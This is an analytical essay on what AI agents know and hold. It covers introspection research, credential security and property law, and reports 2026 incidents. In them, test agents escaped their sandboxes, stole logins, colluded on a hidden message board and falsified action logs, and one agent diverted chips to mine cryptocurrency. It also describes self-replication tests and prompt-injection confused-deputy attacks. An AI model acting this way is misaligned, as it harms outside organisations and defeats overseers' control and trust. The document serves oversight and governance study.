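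Newer and larger models were generally no better at this sorting, although Claude models improved. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. Some lowered their forecasts after failing at earlier tasks in the same conversation, but others did not. The models decided which tasks to take on roughly rationally given their forecasts, so they chose badly mainly because the forecasts were wrong.

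Work from 2026 has similar findings. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) builds on a 2022 finding that models can predict which factual questions they will answer correctly. It studies agents that use tools over many steps and reports that they too are systematically overconfident. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) notes that smaller models tend to be overconfident on all kinds of tasks, and larger ones mainly on difficult tasks.

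A model's claim that it can do something is weak evidence until an inspector has watched it do so. If a model mostly errs by overstating its abilities, its statements that it can't do something should in principle be stronger evidence than its statements that it can. This doesn't hold if the developer trained the model to give modest answers, or if the model has a reason to hide what it can do.

### Describing trained behaviour

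Researchers have also asked whether models can describe general tendencies they acquired in training. Betley, Bao and colleagues argued in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) that models are aware of behaviours they have learned, and *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) looked for the simplest conditions under which such awareness appears. This awareness would be surprising when the training examples never name the behaviour. If a model is trained on thousands of risky bets that never use the word "risky" and then describes itself as a risk-taker, it can't have copied the description from those examples.

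Some self-descriptions also change when behaviour changes. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) examines models that became broadly harmful after further training on narrow material. These models described themselves as more harmful, even with no examples of their bad behaviour in the prompt. After another round of training improved their behaviour, their descriptions shifted back. The pattern was strong in models trained on trivia but weaker and less consistent in models trained on computer code, partly because those often answered with irrelevant code. The paper recommends supplementing behavioural tests by asking models about their own dispositions.

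Researchers have also tested whether a model has better access to its own behaviour than an outsider does. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses to hypothetical situations. These models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did.

But this kind of self-knowledge may be quite narrow. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models learned to predict their answers to individual prompts, but the training did not improve their knowledge of how they tend to behave across many situations. A person might likewise predict correctly that he will order coffee tomorrow without realising that he is addicted to caffeine. The two results from 2026 do not necessarily conflict, since a drastic change such as becoming harmful could be easier to report than an ordinary habit.

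### Planting a thought

When a model correctly describes its internal state, it may only be repeating what people have written about language models. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to rule this out by changing that state and checking whether the report changed too. Lindsey works at Anthropic and tested the company's Claude models.

Jack Lindsey's "Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models" tests whether models can detect a concept planted in their internal activity. To obtain a concept such as "all caps", Lindsey recorded a model's activity while it processed text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a comparison text. He then told the model that he might plant a thought, added the difference to its activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it noticed one. In the best cases, the model reported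 an unexpected thought and named it correctly before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, did this about 20% of the time when he planted the concept in the right place and at the right strength.

The result shows that some reports depend on the model's internal state, but most attempts fail, and Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. Even in successful trials, he could verify only that the model had detected and named a thought. Extra details, such as a remark that the thought felt too intense, may have been made up. Ordinary use also doesn't involve planted thoughts, so it is unclear how far the results apply outside the experiment.

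Another of Lindsey's experiments gives a reason not to take a model's admissions at face value. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's answer and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model normally called the word an accident. But if he also planted the concept of bread in the model's activity before that point, it tended to accept the word as intentional, even though he had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

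### Admissions and denials

Criminal courts treat an accurate admission as good evidence of knowledge. The airline supervisor in Montego Bay made the case much easier to prove when she said she was aware of contraband in the suitcases. Similarly, if an agent accurately lists the credentials it can use, that is evidence that the system has information about them. The list doesn't have to come from introspection, since the agent could have read about its credentials in its settings, just as the supervisor learned about the ganja from a porter. In this respect, the law's standard for knowledge is easier to meet than Lindsey's, which requires a report to depend on the internal state it describes.

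A denial is much harder to interpret, whether it comes from a model or a person, because its wording usually doesn't show which of several explanations is right. The model may be wrong. Lindsey notes that models sometimes claim to lack knowledge that they have, and Gekhman and colleagues found facts that a model could recognise but never produced. A denial may also be a product of training. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in Lindsey's exercises, and versions trained not to refuse did better, even though both had the same original training. Finally, the model may be concealing something. Lindsey's experiments did not test for that, although he speculates that better introspection could make models better at deception.

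Legally, the operator's knowledge matters, not the model's, because the model isn't a person. But the model's reports can affect what the operator knows. A company whose agent keeps reporting that it has access to somebody else's database can hardly claim ignorance, and if the company deliberately avoids checking, it starts to look wilfully blind. The agent's denial gives the company less protection, because if the company has other reasons to suspect access, accepting the agent's "no" is a poor substitute for checking the access logs.

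### What a failed test proves

Suppose an inspector has to certify that a model lacks some hazardous knowledge. She asks hundreds of questions, and the model fails them all. This shows that her questions did not elicit the knowledge, but the model may still have it.

In several of these experiments, a slightly less persistent inspector would have reached the wrong conclusion. An inspector who used only 50-token prompts would have missed most of *Beloved*. One who drew 1,000 samples but used no probe would have missed some of the facts about spouses and authors, and one who did not retrain the model would have missed most of the facts that Deeb and Roger had tried to erase. Balasubramanian and colleagues provide another example. They transferred patterns of internal activity between models, and a pattern from a 4-billion-parameter model raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a set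 of mathematics questions from 61.1% to 71.3% without any training. The developer's own further training had reached only 67.8%, so even the finished product's score could underestimate what the original weights could do.

How much a failed test should reassure her depends on how likely the test was to succeed if the knowledge was there. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the knowledge, and her test never finds knowledge that isn't there. If the test detects real knowledge 80% of the time, then after a failure the chance that the model has it is

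(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

If a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some piece of knowledge, and a test that detects such knowledge only 30% of the time finds none, the chance is still about 41%, so she has learned very little. Repeating the test would help if each attempt had an independent chance of detecting the knowledge, but if one kind of question fails to elicit it, similar questions may fail too.

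A researcher could estimate how often a test detects hidden knowledge by deliberately hiding some in a model and looking for it. Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays while leaving the second half of its layers unchanged, then trained only that half to suppress them. The model's accuracy on the birthdays fell from about 98% to 35%. Retraining it on some of them brought its accuracy on the others back to 83%, so the test could find knowledge that was certainly there. Deeb and Roger warn that the test might still fail if each fact were hidden in a different part of the model. Their other experiment with birthdays suggests that planted facts may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

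Evidence about how a developer trained a model can help show that the model lacks certain knowledge. If the developer can show that it left a subject out of the training data, and strong attempts to draw out the knowledge also fail, the two kinds of evidence support each other. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who regard resistance to many kinds of tampering as strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, but they describe their own attacks as only a lower bound on what the most effective attack could achieve. A filter can also miss documents on the subject, and someone would have to check that the developer used it.

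Skills are harder to test than facts. Deeb and Roger could retrain a model on some facts without teaching it the ones they tested, because the facts were independent of each other. They point out that programming exercises aren't independent, since practising one helps with the next. If a model starts writing working code after an inspector has trained it on other code, the inspector can't easily tell whether the training uncovered the skill or taught it.

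## Tools, credentials and digital wallets

Access to a tool should be easier to check than knowledge in a model's weights. Before an agent can read a calendar or pay a bill, another computer has to accept its request, and that computer can keep a record. How much someone can learn from the record depends on what the computer checks.

### How software grants access

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. For example, a traveller can let a calendar service read her flight times from an airline. The airline's system issues a token, a string of characters that the calendar service includes in each request.

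The simplest kind of credential is a bearer token, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (RFC 6750; Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines as a token that works for anyone who has it. A cinema ticket works the same way, and so does the travel company's payment key. In *Back to the Future* (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, warns that such keys and tokens don't prove who is using them, and that people often leave them unprotected in settings files and logs.

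A proof-of-possession token can be used only with a secret key. In the version described by RFC 9449, a 2023 standard, the agent's software creates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to the service that issues the token. The issuer ties the token to the public key. For each request, the software uses the private key to sign a short message that includes the web address, the time and a fingerprint of the token. The receiving server checks the signature with the public key. A thief who finds only the token in a log can't produce the signature.

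Despite its name, a "proof of possession" signature shows only that the sender could use the private key. Someone else may also have a copy. Keeping the key in a chip that never releases it makes copying much harder, but someone who takes over the agent's computer may still be able to make the chip sign requests.

The owner of a resource can use an access list to record who may use it and what each user may do. The server identifies the user making a request and then checks the list. Stealing the list doesn't give a thief access. But the server usually identifies users by a password or a token, so a thief who has an employee's password gets whatever access the list gives that employee.

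### One agent calls one tool

Suppose the travel company wants its agent to book rooms through a hotel chain's website. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. An employee logs in to the hotel chain's system and approves access to the company's bookings. The system issues a token.
2. The software that runs the agent stores the token in a settings file or, preferably, an encrypted vault.
3. A customer asks for a room. The model writes a request that names the booking tool and gives the dates.
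4. The software attaches the token and sends the request to the hotel chain.
5. The hotel chain's server checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and covers bookings. It then books the room and logs the request.

The agent's software stores and presents the token, which may never appear in the model's prompt. In that case, the model couldn't repeat the token if an inspector asked for it, although the deployed system can book as many rooms as the token allows. If the software puts the token in the prompt instead, the model can copy it into an email or pass it to another agent.

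Only the hotel chain can revoke the token, usually at the travel company's request. Deleting it from the agent's settings has no effect on copies elsewhere. A revoked token may still work until it expires if it contains a signed list of permissions and an expiry date, because a server can check these without contacting the issuer. A ten-minute token therefore limits the damage better than a one-year token, but NIST notes that people often give agents long-lived credentials because that is the quickest way to get them running.

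### Another meaning of "capability"

In computer security, a capability is a reference that both names a resource and permits its use. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the term in 1966. An ordinary file name only identifies a file, and the system still has to check whether a program may open it. A capability works more like a private link that lets anyone who has it edit an online document.

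Having a security capability does not depend on skill. A model might be able to write excellent database commands without having a security capability for any database. A three-line script with the right reference could delete a database. An operator can also give a program a security capability, or withhold it, without changing the program's skills.

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) explains why it helps to combine a resource's name with the permission to use it. A company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user gave the billing file's name as the destination for some output, the compiler overwrote the records. The user had no permission to access that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to distinguish its own permission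 from the user's. If users had been required to supply a security capability for the output file, this user could not have named the billing file, because he had no capability for it.

An AI agent can be confused in much the same way. Someone who can't open a company's customer list might hide instructions in a web page telling the company's agent, which can open it, to email the list to a stranger. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST thinks preventing such attacks takes several measures together, including giving agents minimal access and deciding access by fixed rules that don't depend on the model.

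### Permission and reach

Hardy's user had no permission to change the billing file but could cause the compiler to change it. The computer scientist Mark Miller uses "authority" to mean what a program can cause, including through other programs. Flanders uses the same word for a legal right, so "reach" is a clearer name here.

Reach resembles constructive possession, since both extend to things that someone else holds. Suppose the travel company's booking agent has no payment key but can send invoices to a second agent that does. If the payment agent pays every invoice, the booking agent can spend the money about as freely as if it had the key. This is like Henderson's friend keeping the guns but following Henderson's instructions. If the payment agent pays only invoices that match a confirmed booking, the booking agent's reach is much smaller. An inspector would have to read the payment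 agent's rules to tell the two cases apart, because the booking agent's credentials are the same in both.

But unlike reach, constructive possession usually requires intent. The booking agent's reach includes payments that nobody has thought of making. Reach also has no obvious limit. An agent that can send email might persuade an accountant to transfer money, but it would be strange to count the accountant's signing powers among the agent's holdings.

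One reasonable cut-off is to count what other programs will do automatically and leave out what a person has to approve. This works only if the person actually considers each request. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" by reflex. Approval is then close to automatic, and an inspector should probably count whatever it gives access to.

### Legal control of digital assets

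Property law has difficulty with things that have no physical form. Newman and Smith, two law professors helping to write a new summary of American property law, start with physical things in *Capturing Intangibles in a Property Restatement* (2024). A person possesses a physical thing once she has effective control of it and shows that she intends to keep others out. Her possession continues after she lets go. A woman who leaves her car at the airport and flies to Australia still possesses it, as long as she can return to it and nobody else has taken it.

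The idea of possession works for cars because two people can rarely use one car for different purposes at once, and anyone can see that a parked car probably belongs to somebody. Neither is true of data files. Newman and Smith suggest that "possessing" a file could only mean having ready access to at least one copy. But that doesn't show how many other copies exist or who can use them.

Newman and Smith therefore oppose extending possession to data in general. They would cautiously allow claims for conversion, the civil wrong of taking over or destroying someone's property, when a person knowingly cuts off all of another's access to a file. Deleting the only copy might qualify, but making another copy would not. Credentials fit this rule poorly because a password is valuable mainly when other people don't have it, so copying it can cause harm even if the owner keeps access. They leave interests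 in secrecy to other areas of law, such as privacy.

They are more comfortable with assets recorded in a registry. An internet domain name has one registered owner, so tampering with the registry can deprive that owner of control much as theft would. They think similar reasoning may apply to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. A digital wallet stores the private keys that authorise changes to the ledger, not the coins themselves.

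Since 2022, Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for US states, has included a test for control of digital assets. A person controls an electronic record if the system in which it is recorded gives her the power to enjoy substantially all of its benefit, and the exclusive power to keep others from that benefit and to transfer control. She must also be able to identify herself as having these powers, which she can do with a cryptographic key, but the test doesn't require intent.

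Article 12 uses "exclusive" in an unusual way, because a person can share a power with someone else and still hold it exclusively. But she does not hold it exclusively if she needs the other person's cooperation to use it and he doesn't need hers.

English law traditionally divided personal property into physical things and rights that people enforce by suing, such as debts. Under the UK's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, something can be property even if it belongs to neither group. The Act doesn't define control, so the courts will have to decide what it takes to control a digital asset.

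### A wallet, a shared key and a bank limit

No court seems to have applied these rules to an AI agent's wallet, so what follows is inference. Suppose the travel company puts $5,000 of digital currency in a wallet and lets the agent use the key. If the company keeps a copy of the key, it has control under Article 12. The agent can't have legal control because it isn't a person, but it can spend all $5,000.

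It is less clear whether the company has control if the agent created the key and stored it where the company can't read it. Article 12 lets a person have control through another party who acknowledges holding the asset for her, but that party must also be a person. A court might treat the agent as part of the company's own system and find that the company has control through it. That finding would be hard to maintain if the agent stopped following instructions, and no person would then control the $5,000, although the agent could still spend it.

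Suppose the company shares the key with a contractor, and either can spend the money alone. Under Article 12, both have control. If the contractor's key instead worked only together with the company's, while the company's key worked by itself, the contractor would have no control. With the contractor's key, the agent could then propose payments but not make them.

A thief who copied the company's key could also spend the coins, but the ledger would not change until he did. Under Newman and Smith's approach, copying the key would probably not be conversion, but using it to move the coins could be.

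Article 12 excludes bank deposits, and the UK Act makes little difference to them because a balance is a debt the bank owes its customer, and English law already treated such debts as property. Suppose the company has $10,000 in the bank and gives the agent a card with a limit of $200 a day. The company has a claim to the full balance, but the agent can spend at most $6,000 in a 30-day month. The bank enforces the limit on its own computers, so the agent can't raise it by changing its own settings.

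*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar arrangement for buying flights. The booking service would store the card and could enforce a spending limit, whereas an agent given the card number and a budget in its prompt may be tricked or make a mistake. A limit on each card isn't enough if the agent can obtain more cards. With ten, it could spend $2,000 a day unless the bank also limited the account.

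### Offences that count credentials

Some criminal offences depend on how many items of this kind a person possesses. A US federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1029(a)(3), makes it a crime to possess fifteen or more counterfeit or unauthorised "access devices" knowingly and with intent to defraud. Access devices include cards, codes, account numbers and other means of accessing an account to obtain money, goods or services.

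Someone with fourteen stolen card numbers doesn't commit this offence, though he may commit others. A neighbouring provision covers people who use unauthorised devices to obtain at least $1,000 within a year. The threshold of fifteen presumably keeps small cases out of federal court. It also means prosecutors don't have to show what each card was worth or that anyone used it.

The number of devices can't replace intent, because innocent people can reach it. The statute counts lost, expired and cancelled devices as "unauthorized", so a man with fifteen expired bank cards in a drawer has enough devices for the offence but no plan to defraud anyone.

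The Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, takes a similar approach. Article 6 covers possession of passwords, access codes and hacking programs with the intent that someone use them for crimes such as breaking into a computer. Countries may opt out of the possession offence or require a minimum number of items, though one password may be enough to break in. The article doesn't cover authorised security testing, for which a tester might hold thousands of passwords.

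If an agent collected stolen passwords, prosecutors would have to prove the operator's knowledge and intent. A company can limit its own agent's credentials without asking about intent, because exceeding the limit carries no prison sentence. But the number of credentials is a crude measure of what the agent can do. One administrator's password may open every account in a company, while an agent that renews its token every hour uses 24 in a day but may never have more than one valid token at a time.

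### An identity for the agent

Counting an agent's credentials is harder when the agent uses someone else's. NIST reports that people often give agents their own passwords, and the records then show that person's name whether the person or the agent acted. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

South and colleagues propose doing this with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, and another identifies the agent and can describe its limitations. The user signs a third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and authorises the agent to act for her. It can include limits on what the agent may do, an expiry date and an address where services can check whether she has revoked the token. Before accepting a booking, a hotel chain could use the tokens to verify who had sent the agent and what she had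 allowed it to do.

A user can limit an agent's tasks, for example by telling it only to draft a financial report, or its resources, for example by letting it read only one folder. South and colleagues think resource limits should be the foundation, since ordinary software can enforce them even if someone tricks the model. A language model could translate the user's plain-English wishes into exact rules for her to approve. But resource limits don't control what an agent does with its resources, so an agent that may read the customer list and send email can still email the list to the wrong person.

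Delegation gets harder when one agent asks another for help. In an example from South and colleagues, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and passes on its own limits. The accounting agent replies with its interpretation of those limits, such as read-only access to two columns of the 2025 transactions, and the user or the first agent approves it. Some restrictions then work only if the accounting agent's side enforces them, which South and colleagues acknowledge is a critical point of failure.

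The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes cryptographic credentials that an agent can pass on only with the same or narrower permissions. It also describes VERA, a system that treats delegations as links in a network. If someone cancels one link, a shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent chain of authorisation still leads to it. This is sensible when two departments use the same agent, but a manager who cancels her department's permission may not end the agent's access.

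Much of this is still at the planning stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked in their draft for NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how organisations should issue and revoke agents' keys and how agents could prove their authority to act. The draft left out external agents from untrusted sources, which are probably the hardest to identify. NIST received about 650 responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, and has since decided to look at consumers' agents as well as companies'.

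*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., October 2026) sets out ten tenets. According to Biometric Update's summary, they include making each agent traceable to whoever launched it, keeping its access temporary and revocable, and recording its actions in a log it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

Identifying agents also affects the people they act for, and Flanagan (2026) asks how in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* One drawback, according to South and colleagues, is that if a few large companies handle every agent's login, they can track what each user's agents do across many services.

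### What an issuer's records can show

To find out what an agent can access, an inspector might start with the records of the organisations that issued its credentials. These records are good evidence on some questions but nearly useless on others.

| Question | Can the issuer's records answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the issuer create this credential, and what does it permit? | Yes |
| Has the issuer cancelled it? | Yes, though some services may accept it until it expires |
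| When did someone use it? | Often, if the services that accept it keep logs and share them |
| Who used it? | Not reliably for a bearer token; proof of possession narrows it to whoever could use the private key |
| How many copies exist? | No |
| Does the agent have credentials from other issuers? | No |
| Can the agent get the same access through another agent? | Only if the records cover the whole chain of requests |

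Copied secrets are the most serious gap. If an agent copies its payment key to an outside server and never uses the copy, the issuer's log won't show that the copy exists. If the copy is used, an unfamiliar network address may reveal it, but a thief can avoid this by sending requests through the company's own network. The agent may also have credentials that nobody meant to give it. NIST warns that agents can find "orphaned" credentials, left behind in a company's systems, and use them to gain more access. A list of the credentials the company gave its agent would not include these.

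Access through another agent is also easy to miss. When a payment agent pays an invoice for a booking agent, the bank's log contains only the payment agent's name, so an inspector who searched it for the booking agent would find nothing. The log would need to record each step from the original request to the payment, and every company involved would have to keep its part of the record.

Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 pointed out that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can use many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The participants wanted more work on withdrawing credentials and on containing agents based on what they are authorised to do.

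A payment service can disable every copy of a key, including copies nobody knows about, by cancelling the key and issuing a new one. A company could do this every week. It would also have to cancel any other tokens obtained with the old key. The agent could copy the new key too, but this is less likely if the key is kept in a vault that the model can't read or in a chip that never releases it.

A digital-currency wallet usually has no issuer who can cancel its private key. Anyone can create a key on a laptop without telling anybody, and even the owner can't cancel it. The public ledger shows the coins and every transfer, but not who has the key. If the travel company suspects that someone has copied its key, it has to move the coins to a new wallet before the other holder takes them.

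## What AI agents have held and acquired in trials and incidents

The travel company and its booking agent are invented, but developers have given real agents money, tools and credentials. Some did so in trials, where they decided in advance what the agent would have. In several incidents that became known in 2026, agents obtained far more than anyone had given them, and their operators took days or months to find out.

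### A shop with a balance

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic ran the trial with Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems for safety. According to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the model was "the owner of a vending machine", had to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The inventory had room for about 30 of each product, and the model was not to order far more. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office's messaging service.

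The model had at most something like the butler's custody, even though it was called an owner. Its email tool could not send real email. Andon Labs played the wholesaler, and Anthropic did not make this apparent to the model. If an inspector had asked the model what it had, its answer would probably have included a working email account.

The shop lost money, and Anthropic recalled in December 2025 that employees had talked the model into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The employees did not control the prices but could get a price lowered by asking, so the stock was partly within their reach in the sense used earlier.

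For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, added shops in New York and London, and had another agent, "Seymour Cash", set goals and approve the shopkeeper's strategies. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the business became profitable, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways fell by half, but Seymour Cash struggled with authority. Anthropic changed the models and the management at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the supervision helped.

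In a later trial, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, one Claude agent offered another $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. It explained that its user had allowed it to buy one thing under $5 as a gift to itself. The $5 limit counts as a resource cap, though the ping-pong balls would presumably belong to the user by law.

### Tests of self-replication

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models have the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet. Tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying compute from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests in RepliBench, its benchmark for these skills. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

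The models did best at obtaining money and compute. They struggled to copy themselves onto the compute and to keep their access to it. The early stages, where an agent obtains resources, matter most for a resource cap because a cap covers what an agent can obtain as well as what it already holds.

The tasks were simplified, though, and AISI considered real-world success unlikely at the time. A system would have to complete several stages in a row without anyone noticing. With four stages and an independent 60% chance of success at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6^4). These results are now more than a year old, and the agents in the next case could do much more.

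### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran the agents in isolated environments and switched off some of the usual safeguards so the tests would show the models' full abilities. Agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage.

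The table summarises what the agents had, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Holding | What OpenAI gave the agents | What they obtained without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Tools for running code and installing software from an internal store | The public internet and administrator access to the internal store |
| Credentials | The permissions needed to install software | 14 logins belonging to Hugging Face users, and credentials for the company's servers, private network, code and internal messaging |
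| Compute | The isolated environments | The ability to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset workers, which process users' data, and in computing space that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal |
| Files | The test tasks and the software to attack | Four private code repositories and parts of private datasets, including a 731 MB file |

OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. It estimates that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The agents posted on the board using only the permissions that OpenAI had given them for installing software, so an accurate list of their permissions would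 not have included the board.

The board also changed what each agent had. After one agent found the 14 logins on 10 July and posted them there, any agent that read the board could use them.

The agents at first held fourteen credentials, one short of the fifteen specified in the US statute on unauthorised access devices, and they soon had more. But a single credential from Hugging Face's own systems gave one agent read-only, administrator-level access to an inventory of a whole cluster of servers.

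Some of what agents acquired remained usable after those agents had stopped. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping an agent therefore doesn't remove what it has collected, just as replacing the travel company's model would leave the payment key in the settings.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

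OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and twelve days after they first reached the internet. Hugging Face had cut off the attackers on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data.

Some people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff traced the activity to the security tests but advised against stopping them. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken over the internal store with administrator rights. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported a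 software flaw to the store's developer. The tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

Even the company had trouble keeping track of its own weights. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family had been shut down, but six days later they found another version still running.

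Nearly all of this timeline comes from OpenAI. METR's two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company and read about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. They took no payment, but OpenAI defined the scope and could redact non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in its report. METR did not examine how OpenAI detected or investigated the breach, so its report is much stronger evidence of what the agents did than of who knew about it.

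In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called the terms of access extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has. That demand seems fair when the question is what a company knew.

### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to check its own logs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026). Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet and then gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real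 systems, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that the earliest incidents took place in April and that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything. Anthropic therefore took about 12 to 17 weeks to discover the first incident, and might have taken much longer if OpenAI had said nothing.

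OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automatically generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes the incidents to misconfigured test environments supplied by third parties. So what the model could reach depended partly on another company's settings. An inventory based on how the tests were supposed to work would not have included internet access.

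### Mining on borrowed chips

In these two cases, agents acquired things that belonged to strangers. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper from a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes an agent that misused server access it already had. The team was training the agent, called ROME, which could use tools and run code on the company's servers. A firewall at Alibaba's cloud business reported a burst of security violations from those servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

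The team first suspected an outside attacker or a configuration error. But the violations kept happening, and when the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. They report that the agent diverted chips from training to mining cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside computer. Neither action was part of the agent's tasks or needed to complete them.

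If this is right, the agent gained no chips. It used the ones it had for a purpose nobody had approved, so a cap on the number of chips would not have prevented the mining.

Nobody outside the team appears to have confirmed the story. The evidence is the team's own firewall alerts and logs. The team's account omits the dates, the number of chips, the amount of currency and who held the private key for any coins the agent mined. The account appears only in a paper that has not been peer reviewed, according to Particle News' *Alibaba-affiliated AI agent ROME caught diverting GPUs for secret crypto mining*. CoinCentral's *The AI That Went Rogue* reports that Alibaba and the lead researchers did not respond to requests for comment.

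The agent's purpose is also unclear. The researchers call the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of training, which, as *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue* points out, could mean either an accidental by-product or a step towards some goal. The distinction matters to a court that asks about intent, but the chips were unavailable for training either way.

### Who possessed the 14 logins?

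The Hugging Face logins are useful for testing the legal elements because they are unusually well documented. The agent that found them checked that they allowed it to make changes on the platform, which shows it had the power to use them. It then posted them for other agents, which suggests a purpose.

METR concluded from the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They joined anyway because they expected it to help the group cheat on the tests and were inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent declined after writing that another agent's activity was malicious.

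This evidence would make a strong case against a human defendant, but it is imperfect. METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI models that it describes as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts. METR saw no similar interest in falsifying the written reasoning, but that reasoning may not reveal everything that led to an action.

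The agents still did not possess the logins in law, because they aren't persons. OpenAI is the obvious alternative, since its servers hosted the message board and its staff could have read or deleted anything there. Under the suitcase rule from property law, it may have possessed the files without knowing about them. Knowing possession is much harder to show. OpenAI says its responders discovered Hugging Face credentials on 20 July and contacted Hugging Face the same day so that it could replace them. Nothing published indicates that, before then, anyone at OpenAI knew about the logins or meant to control them.

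A prosecutor could instead argue wilful blindness, and the warnings in May, June and early July would help. But under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, the prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI was aware of a high probability that its agents had stolen logins and deliberately avoided confirming it. The alarms in June and July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and staff did investigate them. Letting the tests continue looks more like misjudgement than deliberate avoidance. A court would also have to decide whether to combine what separate teams knew. A company that saw the same signs now, after reading OpenAI's report, and chose not to investigate would have a weaker defence.

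Agents had also stored credentials in an account on another company's service. One of that company's users owned and controlled the account, and presumably did not know the credentials were there. This resembles the earlier example of a payment key copied to an outside server.

### How often does this happen?

These cases are hard to turn into meaningful rates. There were three incidents in 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000, but many of those runs may have had no route to the internet, and such runs don't show what a model does when it finds one. Anthropic's review could also have missed cases.

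In the OpenAI tests, the share of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face depends on which agents are counted. The company launched tens of thousands of agents. If the number was 30,000, about 2% of them took part. But METR found that of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. The 700 cases of misconduct are also not independent, because the agents were reading each other's messages and encouraging each other. For some purposes, it would be more accurate to count them as one incident.

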